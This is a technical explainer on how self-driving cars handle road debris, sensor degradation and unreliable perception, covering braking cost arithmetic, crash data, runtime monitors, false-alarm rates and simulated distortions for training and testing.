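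Low objects are difficult to detect because the software has to separate them from the road. If the car's nose dips 0.1 degrees more than the software calculates, the estimated height of the road 60 metres ahead is wrong by about 10 centimetres, which is enough to hide the steel plate.

There is little public evidence of how well commercial systems do this. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) cites a system by Ramaiah and Kundu that used two cameras to measure depth and identified small, stationary debris with 90% accuracy. TParts' *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*, an article on a parts seller's blog, reports that Tesla introduced a more detailed occupancy network in February 2025 to improve how Smart Summon handles moving gate arms. Smart Summon is a low-speed parking feature, and the article gives no results for debris.

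### Motion and deformation

The wind itself can reveal how heavy something is. It pushes on a stationary object with a force of roughly

F = ½ × ρ × C × A × w²

where ρ is the density of air (1.2 kg/m³), A is the area facing the wind, w is the wind speed and C is a drag coefficient, about 1 for a box. The box slides once this force exceeds its weight multiplied by the friction coefficient between cardboard and road. With sides of 50 centimetres and a coefficient of 0.4, an empty box of 1 kilogram starts to slide at about 5 metres per second, a gentle breeze. The same box with 15 kilograms of tools inside needs about 20 metres per second, a gale. A box that slides along in a light wind is therefore almost certainly empty, while one that stays still in calm air could be either.

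Software can detect a flexible object by tracking several points on its surface. If two corners are 40 centimetres apart in one frame and 25 in the next, and the measurement error is 5 centimetres, the object has probably folded. A walking person's outline also changes, so the software has to rule out a person before it treats folding as a sign of a harmless object. Heavy objects, such as a chain or a wet tarpaulin, can also be flexible.

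Other traffic offers more evidence. An object that flutters up in the wake of the car ahead is probably light, but one that moves after a car hits it may not be. In Austin in June 2025, a car struck a stationary piece of debris, and a Waymo travelling behind it at 31 mph (50 km/h) was damaged when it hit the debris moving across the road, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), an independent website's copy of a report Waymo filed with the regulator. Swerving by other vehicles can also warn of debris. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites work by Concas and Kamrani, who detected swerving very accurately from motion data that connected vehicles share.

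All these cues take time to collect, and the car keeps getting closer meanwhile.

### When braking pays

Let p be the probability that an object is a real hazard. Count the cost of a needless hard stop as 1 and the cost of hitting a real hazard as 100, and assume at first that a hard stop always prevents the collision and costs nothing when the hazard is real. Driving on then has an expected cost of 100p, while braking hard costs 1 - p. Braking is better if

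100p > 1 - p, or p > 1/101

The threshold is therefore about 1%. A car that follows this rule will stop needlessly for many objects, and in cases right at the threshold, 99 of every 100 stops will be unnecessary. If the shape under the tarpaulin could be a person, the harm from a collision might be rated 10,000 instead of 100, which lowers the threshold to 0.01%.

A vehicle close behind raises the threshold for braking hard. Suppose a hard stop has a 5% chance of causing a rear-end collision, which counts as a loss of 40. This adds 2 to the expected loss from braking, whether or not the hazard is real. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, braking hard is then better than driving on only if 100p > 3 - p, or p is above about 3%.

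The car can also slow down gently. Suppose that this costs 0.2 in lost time and discomfort, does not endanger the vehicle behind, and reduces the expected cost of a real hazard from 100 to 40, because it gives the software longer to identify the object and leaves less speed to lose. The expected costs are then:

| Probability of a hazard | Drive on | Slow gently | Brake hard, nobody behind | Brake hard, vehicle close behind |
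|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 2.20 | 0.95 | 2.95 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 4.20 | 0.90 | 2.90 |

Gentle slowing is the best choice from about 0.3% up to 2% when nobody is behind the car, and up to nearly 7% when a vehicle is close behind. The 1% threshold for a hard stop no longer applies once the car has this third option.

Braking gently while identifying an object can prevent a collision. Suppose a car at 100 km/h detects an object 85 metres ahead and needs 1.5 seconds to identify it. If the car keeps its speed during that time, it has 43 metres left but needs 55 to stop at 7 m/s², so it hits the object at about 46 km/h. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during that time, it has 46 metres left and needs 44. These figures leave out the short delay before the brakes reach full force, which would use up the small margin.

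The calculation depends on a reliable value for p, and an anomaly score doesn't supply one. A high score means an object is unusual. To turn it into a probability of harm, developers need records of what happened when cars encountered similar objects.

### Needless braking in 695,000 Teslas

The US investigation of unexpected braking covered about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA opened it in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act, as Reuters reported on 2 July in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency itself had received 1,182 complaints. Adding Tesla's records and removing duplicates brought the total to 25,900 incidents.

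In a typical complaint, a car travelling at motorway speed with adaptive cruise control on lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², less than half of what tyres can achieve on a dry road. The investigation was not about automatic emergency braking, which is a separate system.

NHTSA did not mention debris in its closing summary. Drivers reported no vehicle or obstacle ahead, and many described sunny roads with shadows across them. That suggests the software mistook a pattern of light for an obstacle, rather than overreacting to a real bag or box. Debris may still have played a part in some incidents, since a driver could overlook a small object.

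The agency identified no collisions. If 25,900 incidents really produced none, the collision risk was probably below 1 in 8,600 per incident, at the 95% confidence level. This suggests that brief, moderate braking carries little collision risk. It is much weaker evidence about a full stop by a driverless car, because these drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, a presentation from NHTSA, counts 446 rear-end crashes involving automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. In 97% of them, the other vehicle ran into the automated one. Among the automated vehicles that were hit, those without a safety driver were already stationary in 78% of cases and slowing down in 9%. Hard braking therefore seems to account for at most a small share of these crashes. Wiacek does not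 say how many of the stops were needless, so the figures can't show how dangerous false alarms are.

### Debris strikes by automated vehicles

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) breaks down 127 single-vehicle forward impacts from the same crash reports, all of which occurred with the automated system engaged. Fallen debris was a factor in 17% of the 106 impacts without a safety driver and 33% of the 21 with one, or about 25 impacts. Chains, cables and ropes account for about 15 more. In one case the debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on.

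Espeland gives no mileage, so a crash rate cannot be calculated from these counts. They also do not show whether the software missed an object, detected it too late or judged it harmless. Individual reports give a little more information about which of these happened.

Platform Aeronaut has reports of three incidents involving Waymos and loose objects on the road. In April 2026, debris flew over the central barrier of a highway in San Mateo, California, and landed in the lane of a driverless Waymo travelling at 63 mph (101 km/h). The car began to slow but hit it. A month later in Phoenix, a Waymo travelling at 20 mph steered left of some debris but still hit it with its front right side. A vehicle had to be towed after each of these two crashes. In Sunnyvale, California, a spare tyre fell off a motorhome and bounced towards a Waymo that was slowing down for it.

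The cars reacted in all three cases, so their software had evidently detected something. The Phoenix car may have misjudged the width of the debris or its own clearance. A detection failure is more plausible in Chandler, Arizona, where a Waymo hit a small round object in the middle of its lane at 44 mph (71 km/h) in June 2024. The account on Platform Aeronaut mentions no braking or steering, though the software may have detected the object and classed it as small enough to drive over. In Tempe in January 2025, something propelled a small piece of debris into the side of a Waymo travelling at 64 mph (103 km/h), according to Platform Aeronaut, and detecting it could have done little to prevent the impact. All these narratives come from Waymo.

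The most striking failure to avoid a visible object involved a Level 2 system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In September 2025 two men set off from Los Angeles to cross the United States in a Model Y with the system engaged. About 60 miles into the trip, the car hit a metal ramp on the motorway at about 76 mph (122 km/h). Carscoops reports that the ramp was in view for eight seconds, while the car travelled 270 metres. The driver did not intervene in time either. *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025) puts the repair cost at $22,000. Jalopnik reports that a tester at the car reviewer Edmunds had to steer a 2026 Model Y around debris because the software did not avoid it.

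Aurora, a developer of self-driving lorries, reports that one of its vehicles recognised a ladder on the road more than 150 metres away and moved around it. At 65 mph (105 km/h), that distance gives about five seconds' notice. The company also says it has trained its software on debris "ranging from tires to tumbleweeds", but a video of one ladder doesn't show how often the software detects debris.

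### Debris crashes in ordinary traffic

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, estimates that debris was a factor in 319,724 police-reported crashes in the United States from 2018 to 2023, with 32,802 injuries and 433 deaths. National crash databases don't show whether a loose object was debris, so the foundation read 901 crash reports from Michigan, calculated the shares of likely cases that actually involved debris, and applied them to the national totals. Its earlier study, covering 2011 to 2014, found that debris crashes were about four times as likely as other crashes to happen on Interstate highways.

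Crashes that happened after a driver avoided an object made up 11% of debris-related crashes from 2018 to 2023 but 49% of the deaths. That is about eight times as many deaths per crash as when a vehicle hit debris or debris hit a vehicle. The estimate of 210 deaths after avoidance is uncertain because it assumes that 28.2% of 744 possible cases involved debris, a share based on 60 Michigan reports of fatal and serious crashes. Debris was confirmed in five of the seven fatal crashes in those reports, and using that share instead would give about 530 deaths.

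The statistics also leave out drivers who swerved successfully. They are still a good reason for a planner to prefer braking in its lane to swerving suddenly when the object may be harmless.

Vehicle parts, mostly tyres, were involved in 29% of the Michigan debris crashes, and cargo such as sofas and mattresses in 19%. In another 21%, the police could not identify the object. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety doesn't list plastic bags or tumbleweeds among its examples, probably because driving into one rarely leads to a police report. Crash records therefore include hazardous objects but not the harmless ones that drivers pass or run over every day. Without counts of both, developers cannot work out from public data how often an unfamiliar object in the lane is dangerous, which they need to know to decide when a vehicle should brake.

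## Detecting that the input can no longer be trusted

The checks in earlier sections each look for one kind of problem, such as a stain on a lens or an object that fits no known class. A general-purpose monitor runs alongside the driving model and looks for signs of trouble from any cause. It turns those signs into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The car can then slow down, ignore a sensor or start its fallback. Tesla's degradation detection system, which NHTSA is investigating, checks only for poor visibility.

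Without an alarm, a planner treats distorted data as accurate. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights. The researchers altered the information that perception passed to the planner in 9,661 of them. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. The test covered only one junction, so other roads could give different results.

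### Disagreement between sensors

One score compares two sensors' measurements of the same object. If the camera puts a van at distance d_c and the radar puts it at d_r, the score is

D = |d_c - d_r| / √(σ_c² + σ_r²)

where σ_c and σ_r are the usual errors of the two sensors. With errors of 2 metres and 0.5 metres, a difference of 3 metres gives a D of about 1.5, which is ordinary. A difference of 10 metres gives 4.9, which almost never happens by chance. A monitor can also count the objects that one sensor detects and the other does not.

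That count needs a baseline, because working sensors often disagree. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the nuScenes data set and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column below is the camera's miss rate multiplied by the lidar's, which is the share of objects both would miss if their misses were independent.

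| Distance | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Neither, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The detectors disagreed about 31% of the objects, so an alarm for every disagreement would be useless. Traffic cones were found only by the camera detector 16.8% of the time, compared with 2.9% for trucks. A monitor should therefore treat a cone missing from the lidar data as routine and a missing truck as suspicious.

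Objects that both detectors miss are a bigger problem, because they cause no disagreement and so trigger no alarm. Within 10 metres, these joint misses were 1.8 times as common as they would have been if the two detectors' misses were independent. The absolute miss rates overstate the danger, since Cao and colleagues also counted a miss when a detector's box overlapped too little with the labelled one. A car that tracks objects from frame to frame should miss fewer objects.

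A disagreement between sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a distorted camera image and corrupted radar data can produce the same large difference. It suggests comparing each sensor's data with a prediction from earlier frames and suspecting the sensor that differs more from it. A majority vote among three sensors is riskier because, in dense fog, the camera and lidar may both report an empty road and outvote the radar, which is right.

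Many driving systems learn to give a degraded sensor less weight rather than determine whether its data can still be trusted. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this hides the degradation without identifying the faulty sensor. The car may then drive normally for weeks without a working backup.

### Sensors that fail together

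If a camera, a lidar and a radar each miss 1% of objects, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same object one time in a million (0.01³).

Now suppose that half of each sensor's misses fall in the 1% of the time when conditions are so bad that every sensor misses 50% of objects. Each sensor still misses 1% overall, and its miss rate in the remaining 99% of the time is about 0.505%. If the misses are independent within each period, the joint rate is

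0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99 × 0.00505³ ≈ 0.00125

That is one object in 800, or 1,250 times the first estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the bad 1%, perhaps a storm of wet snow that fills the air and covers all three sensors. If all three missed exactly the same objects during the storm, the joint rate would be 0.5%, or 5,000 times the first estimate. Testing one sensor at a time cannot reveal this, because each would still miss 1% of objects overall.

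A disagreement monitor can still detect the storm, even though it gives no alarm for objects that all three sensors miss. During the storm, 75% of objects are detected by only one or two of the three sensors, compared with about 1.5% otherwise. A monitor that tracks this share over the last 20 objects would react quickly, but it would have nothing to compare on an empty road.

A sensor's own data can fill that gap. Sezgin and colleagues used their rain and fog recordings to build a monitor that grades each sensor as good, moderate or poor, using measurements such as image sharpness, the distance to the nearest lidar point and the spread of speeds in the radar data. The monitor uses fuzzy logic, in which a reading can count as partly "low" and partly "medium". They preferred this to a neural network because safety engineers can inspect the rules. They defined a good grade by how well the sensor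 measured a test car, so the monitor estimates the sensor's performance as well as detecting bad weather.

### Conflict between successive frames

Like the filter that rejects false wheel speeds, a monitor can compare any sensor's reading with a prediction from earlier readings and the car's own motion. The difference is the *residual*:

r = measured value - predicted value

If a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a parked van 40 metres away, the van should be 38.6 metres away a tenth of a second later. A reading of 38.5 metres is consistent with this, but a reading of 31 metres or no detection of the van is not.

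An autonomous racing car described in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses two thresholds for its residuals. The lower one puts the car into a degraded mode, and the higher one marks a critical error. The car gets its position from both satellites and lidar. Each serves as a backup for the other, so a critical error triggers an emergency stop only when both sources have one at the same time. This rule avoids needless stops, but it fails if both sources go wrong together without producing a large residual.

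Residuals also respond to changes in the dynamics, T. A car that brakes on ice travels further than predicted, and a pedestrian who turns back in the road is not at her predicted position. Slip-based estimation and the updating of β both rely on such differences. But a large residual alone doesn't show whether a sensor has failed or something unexpected has happened on the road. Software that treats surprising readings as sensor errors could therefore discard correct readings of a person who starts to run. A second sensor can help distinguish the two cases by confirming the person's new position.

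Checking whether each camera frame agrees with the one before is a poor way to detect steady faults. If a film of salt has dimmed the image since the start of the trip, the distorted frames still agree with each other.

### Disagreement among networks

An *ensemble* is a set of separately trained networks that process the same input. If network m of M gives an object the probability p_m, the mean and the standard deviation are

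μ = (1/M) × Σ p_m

σ = √((1/M) × Σ (p_m - μ)²)

Suppose three of five networks give a stop sign a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44, a strong indication of trouble. If all five give it 0, the standard deviation is also 0, as it would be on a road without a stop sign.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such an ensemble of five camera-based detectors. They simulated about 2,000 approaches to a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), varying the weather, the light and the objects that partly hid the sign. They required the mean to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it needed for a comfortable stop on a dry road. Of the weather settings, fog and a low or absent sun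 worsened the results most.

On some approaches to a sign, the disagreement gave a useful warning. On a rainy night, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the mean rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres and reached 0.75 about a metre later. The standard deviation was large throughout. The fall in the mean also showed that successive frames conflicted, since a sign should become easier to recognise as the car gets closer.

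In other runs, the detectors agreed on the wrong answer. With the ambulance in the same place in clear weather, the mean probability was effectively zero at the stopping distance, so all five detectors must have given probabilities near zero. In another run, in bright sunshine, the researchers had altered the sign's contrast, texture and colour. The mean fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, and the standard deviation fell too. All five detectors had been trained on the same public image dataset, COCO, so they probably shared some of its gaps.

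Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance for every run, including those in heavy rain. Their formula gives a stopping distance of about 51 metres on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25. A detection at 30 metres therefore counted as early enough even when the car could not have stopped in time, so the results probably understate the danger of rain.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

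The tarpaulin example in the previous section showed how softmax can turn uniformly low scores into a high probability. Unfamiliar input can even produce higher confidence than familiar input. The last layer of a typical network calculates each class score as a weighted sum of *features*, the internal numbers that summarise the input. Suppose the score for "pedestrian" is 2 points higher than the score for "car" when the network processes an ordinary pedestrian, which gives a probability of 88% if these are the only two classes. If an object unlike any the network has processed produces the same features three times as strongly, the lead triples to 6 points and the probability rises to 99.8%.

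Training does little to prevent this, because it corrects the network's confidence only on the training data. Predictions made with 90% confidence may be right far less often in fog, even if they are right nine times out of ten on clear days.

### Out-of-distribution scores

Out-of-distribution scores are meant to measure directly how much an input differs from the training data. Some use the network's output, such as 1 minus the highest class probability, and have the same problems described above. Others use the input itself or the network's features. *InFeR* (2025), a paper on robot navigation, divides common methods into three families.

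A density-based method fits a probability distribution p to the features h of the training data, and then scores a new input by how improbable its features are:

s = -log p(h)

For a single feature with a bell-shaped distribution, a value three standard deviations from the mean scores 4.5 points higher than the mean. Researchers often combine dozens of multidimensional bell curves, because data from sunny motorways and rainy junctions form separate clusters.

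A reconstruction-based method trains a network to compress an input x and rebuild it as x̂. The score is the error, ‖x - x̂‖², which should be larger for unfamiliar inputs. The network may still rebuild some unfamiliar inputs well, especially simple ones such as a uniformly grey image of fog.

A one-class discriminator learns to measure how familiar an input is without modelling the whole distribution. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a version in which a network learns to produce a fixed random output for the training data. If the network fails to produce the expected output for a new input, that input is probably unfamiliar.

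### Invisible ice

None of these methods can find black ice that looks exactly like a wet road. Each method calculates its score from pixels, so identical pixels get the same score, and any threshold low enough to flag the ice would also flag every similar wet road.

An ensemble doesn't help either, because every network receives the same pixels and can classify the road as merely wet. Comparing the camera with the lidar is also unlikely to reveal the ice, since both measure the road's position correctly. The missing information has to come from a thermometer, another vehicle or the tyres. If the car requests a deceleration of 3 m/s² and its accelerometer measures only 1 m/s², the difference reveals the ice within a few tenths of a second, but only after the car has driven onto it.

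The table matches each distortion with the monitors. The warning times are rough estimates.

| Distortion | Earliest cue | Warning time | Monitor most likely to catch it | Monitor likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne weather | Shorter lidar range, false points near the sensor | Minutes as fog thickens, almost none in spray | Sensor disagreement, if the car has radar | Conflict between frames, in steady fog |
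| Glare and dirt | Sun's position on the route, pixels that stay constant | Minutes for glare, none for a splash of mud | Sensor disagreement | Ensemble, if every network receives the same white pixels |
| Low friction | Road temperature, slip reported by other cars | Minutes to hours, or none | Conflict between predicted and measured motion | Image-based out-of-distribution score |
| Unexpected people | Movement that departs from the forecast | Often under a second | Conflict between frames | Sensor disagreement |
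| Unfamiliar objects | Something solid that fits no known class | About 2 to 5 seconds at motorway speed | Out-of-distribution score | Conflict between frames, if the object lies still |

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitor that checks ten frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them produce a false alarm, that is 36 an hour, or one every 100 seconds on average. If the car braked each time, most passengers would find it unacceptable.

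The usual remedy is to require several consecutive alarms before the car reacts. If false alarms are independent, two in a row occur about once in 28 hours and three in a row about once in 28,000 hours.

Waiting for three alarms in a row delays the response to a real fault by at least 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. The delay is longer if the monitor misses some faulty frames. With a 90% chance of an alarm in each faulty frame, three in a row take 3.7 frames on average. With a 50% chance, they take 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds, and the car travels 39 metres. A single alarm at that same 50% chance would take two frames on average.

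Requiring three alarms in a row also helps less when false alarms come in bursts. A shadow that triggers a false alarm usually stays in view for more than one frame. If the 36 false alarms an hour arrive in bursts of ten, there are 3.6 bursts an hour, and the rule removes none of them.

An experiment by Cheng, Briand and Xie, *EvoEye* (2026), shows how large this effect can be. They trained a monitor to predict collisions from the messages that pass between the perception, prediction, planning and control programs of Apollo, an open-source driving system. They tested it in the CARLA simulator at 20 frames a second, in one scenario where other vehicles cut in or braked suddenly on a motorway and another where the car crossed a junction without traffic signals. They set the monitor's threshold for a target false-alarm rate of 5% or 1% per frame. The counts below are calculated from the published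 precision and recall.

| Scenario and target rate | Crashes with a warning: 1 alarm | 3 in a row | Safe drives with a false warning: 1 alarm | 3 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 5% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Motorway, 1% | 21 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Junction, 5% | 98 of 99 | 91 of 99 | 26 of 33 | 18 of 33 |
| Junction, 1% | 64 of 99 | 55 of 99 | 4 of 33 | 2 of 33 |

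On the motorway at the 5% setting, requiring three alarms in a row before warning eliminated false warnings in only 3 of the 42 safe drives that had them. A motorway drive lasted about 430 frames on average, so if false alarms were independent, three in a row would have occurred in only about 5% of safe drives, but they occurred in 78%. Some of those warnings may have followed near misses, which would make them less of a nuisance.

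As with debris in the lane, the vehicle can ease the trade-off by slowing gently at the first alarm and braking hard or stopping fully only if the alarm persists.

### Unusual input or driving failure

A car can drive well on unusual input and badly on familiar input. A street in thick fog may be empty and easy to drive along, while a planner can make a serious mistake at a junction that resembles thousands in its training data. A monitor that only detects novelty would flag the foggy street and miss the mistake at the junction, so *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) checks whether a score can separate success on unfamiliar input from failure on familiar input.

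Some tests of novelty scores don't measure novelty. Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, trained a network to predict hidden parts of driving videos from the rest, and used its prediction error to find clips worth human review. When most of the interesting clips came from the Waymo and BDD100K data sets and the routine ones from nuScenes, the average precision was 0.89, against 0.50 for chance. When all the clips came from nuScenes, it fell to 0.29, against 0.24 for chance. The score had mostly reflected which data set a clip came from. A monitor that separates one company's sunny videos from another's foggy ones well may likewise be detecting a different camera rather than the fog.

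The same video features still contained useful information, since a simple classifier trained on them with labels reached 0.50 on the nuScenes clips. The task was to sort recordings after a drive, so the result does not measure warning times.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether monitors predict failures in VAD, an end-to-end planner, and LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car. They scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

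| What the monitor uses | VAD planner | LaneSegNet |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the camera features | 0.500 | 0.679 |
| Novelty of the bird's-eye-view features | 0.526 | 0.729 |
| Internal features, trained on past failures | 0.844 | 0.780 |
| The model's output, trained on past failures | 0.900 | 0.825 |
| Output and internal features together | 0.890 | 0.811 |

For VAD, the output-based monitor also received the car's own motion and the driving command. The novelty scores were useful for the lane map but almost useless for the planner. Training on past failures helped in both cases. Once a monitor had the model's output, adding internal features did not clearly improve it, so outside testers who cannot inspect a company's network may lose little by working from outputs alone.

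If the car rejected the riskiest fifth of VAD's plans, the failure rate would fall from 31.4% for all plans to 17.1% for the remaining ones. This implies that nearly nine in ten of the rejected plans were failures.

However, a plan counted as a "failure" if its path differed from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average over three seconds, or if it hit a road user whom the human had avoided, and most failures were not crashes. Much of the difference was in speed and timing. After three seconds, 79% of plans were more than 1 metre ahead of or behind the human driver, while 31.5% were more than 1 metre to one side. A fast car builds up such a gap more quickly, which may explain why the car's own motion was so informative. For plans that passed within 1 metre of another road user, the best monitor reached only 0.705. The test also compared plans with recorded drives, so the planner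 could not correct its mistakes.

Cheng and colleagues let the simulated car drive on and defined failure as a collision within the next three seconds. A reconstruction-based monitor reached an AUROC of only 0.579 on the motorway and 0.714 at the junction. Their own monitor, trained on examples of crashes, reached 0.774 and 0.918. When they retrained it on new simulations chosen to expose its errors, the values rose to 0.800 and 0.943.

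The reported median warning times were 4.2 seconds on the motorway and 2.8 seconds at the junction, where a simple rule based on the time to collision gave 1.1 seconds. The researchers labelled a frame as dangerous only in the last three seconds before a crash, so at least half of the first warnings on the motorway came in frames they had labelled safe. The same monitor gave warnings in 42 of the 50 drives that ended safely. Some of the early warnings were therefore probably false alarms that happened to precede a crash.

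A monitor can also look for unusual movement instead of unusual images. In *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a network reconstructs the last few steps of a movement it has already received, so its output can be checked immediately. The score measures how much the error would change the network's last layer if training continued. In a simple driving simulator, the method separated collisions from safe driving better than the alternatives in complex traffic, and it took only 3 or 4 milliseconds per step. Because it works on paths, it could respond to a pedestrian who turns back in the road.

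## Modelling distortions for training and testing

Snowstorms, loose tarpaulins and children who turn back in the road are rare, so developers imitate these events to train or test a driving policy rather than wait for enough real examples. Each method changes only some parts of the driving problem, so one that works for fog may be useless for ice.

| Method | What it changes | Suits | Main weakness |
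|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random noise | O, one pixel or lidar point at a time | Electronic noise in a sensor | Misses anything that spreads across the image or persists |
| Physics-based alteration of recordings | O | Fog, rain, snow, glare, dirt | Nobody in the recording reacts |
| Randomised parameters | Mostly T | Friction, tyre wear, load | Covers only what the simulator has a setting for |
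| Simulated people | T | Departures from the forecast | Surprises only in ways the programmer allowed |
| Generated video | O, and sometimes the objects in the scene | Rare weather, unfamiliar objects | May look right and break the physics |
| Worst-case adversary | O, T or the car's own commands, within a limit | Faults of unknown probability, deliberate attacks | Ignores how likely the disturbance is |

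### Why pixel noise is a poor model of fog

The easiest method adds a separate random number to each pixel and draws new numbers for every frame. This imitates electronic noise well, but not fog, which changes neighbouring pixels together and persists from one frame to the next.

The difference matters because a neural network can average over many pixels. If n pixels each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two of the errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

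σ × √((1 + (n - 1)ρ)/n)

If each pixel's brightness error has a standard deviation σ of 20 levels, the mean error over a patch of 100 pixels has a standard deviation of 2 levels when the errors are independent and about 14 when the correlation ρ between each pair is 0.5. A network trained on independent noise learns to reduce it by averaging over pixels, which hardly helps against an error that the whole patch shares.

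The fog equation also implies that fog reduces contrast more for distant objects than for near ones, whereas pixel noise of a given strength disturbs every pixel equally, regardless of distance.

How long a distortion persists across frames has the largest effect on safety. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is about 1 in 3,000, and tracking software easily bridges shorter gaps. If a fog bank causes the misses, one miss will probably be followed by more, and the chance of five in a row could be close to 20%. A developer who tested only with pixel noise, which varies independently from frame to frame, would wrongly conclude that tracking solves the problem.

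### Altered recordings and corruption benchmarks

A better way to imitate fog is to add it to a recording from a clear day. Software applies the fog equation to the pixels, or its lidar equivalent to the lidar points, using the distance to each. The labels stay valid because adding fog doesn't change where the pedestrians are.

Corruption benchmarks apply a fixed list of alterations, at fixed severities, to a well-known data set and measure how far a model's score falls. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) describes how ImageNet-C helped to make this standard practice for photographs, and how 3D-Corruptions-AD and MultiCorrupt extend it to lidar data from driving.

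These benchmarks are easy to run and repeat, but a model's average score across the listed distortions doesn't measure risk, because it ignores how often each one occurs on the road. Severity levels are software settings, and severity-3 fog may be a hundred times as common on a given route as severity-3 blur. The recordings also don't change in response to the model's steering. If the model would have steered towards the kerb, the next frame still shows the view from the middle of the lane, so its errors never build up.

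A recording altered to simulate bad weather still shows vehicles and pedestrians moving as they did in the original conditions. Even if heavy snow is added to a recording from a sunny day, the tyres still grip as they did on dry asphalt and people walk as they did in the sun.

### Randomised friction and simulated people

Changing the dynamics requires a simulator. In *parameter randomisation*, the simulator draws new values for friction, load or tyre wear at the start of each drive. The policy in the snow lane-keeping study could rely on a single value, and this method prevents that.

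The link between friction and appearance in the simulator matters as much as the range of friction values. If the simulator samples μ independently of the image, the policy learns that a white road is no guide to grip. Rendering all ice as visibly icy instead teaches the policy that a wet-looking road is never frozen. A sensible approach is to sample the surface first and then an appearance that fits it, with enough overlap that a small share of wet-looking roads are black ice.

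How often each condition appears in training also matters. Drawing the friction coefficient μ uniformly between 0.1 and 0.9 puts the car on ice (μ below 0.15) in about 6% of drives, far more than in most cities. This gives the policy useful practice, but it will also learn to drive too cautiously on ordinary days unless the developer gives the icy drives less weight. A policy with memory can do better by estimating μ from how the car responds when it first brakes.

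Simulated pedestrians, unlike recorded ones, can react to the car. One way to create them is to use the noisily rational model, draw goals and values of β from a wide range, and add rare events such as turning back for a dropped phone. However, the policy may learn patterns that exist only in the simulation. For example, if simulated pedestrians always step back when a car approaches, a policy that maximises progress may learn to keep going.

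### An adversary that alters the observation

All these methods need someone to decide how often each disturbance occurs. A worst-case model needs only a limit on its size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define such a model, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds an adversary ν to an ordinary decision process. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the policy another state, ν(s), from a set B(s) of permitted alternatives:

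- ν(s) must belong to B(s)
- the policy π chooses its action a from π(a | ν(s))
- the next state s' follows T(s' | s, a), from the true state s

The adversary therefore changes only the observations the policy receives. In the paper's example, a car plans its route from a satellite position reading, and B(s) contains every position within the receiver's error. If the car doesn't allow for this error, it may turn too early and hit a wall. An ordinary POMDP describes this poorly because its observation function O gives each reading a fixed probability, whereas the adversary always picks the most harmful reading.

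An invented example illustrates the main theoretical result. A lane is either clear or has a person in it, and the adversary may swap the two readings. The car scores 1 for driving on when the lane is clear or braking when someone is there, and 0 otherwise. In the last column, random errors swap 1% of readings and there is no adversary.

| Policy | Adversary, lane clear | Adversary, person in lane | 1% random errors, either state |
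|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the reading | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Always drive on | 1 | 0 | 1 if clear, 0 if not |
| Always brake | 0 | 1 | 0 if clear, 1 if not |
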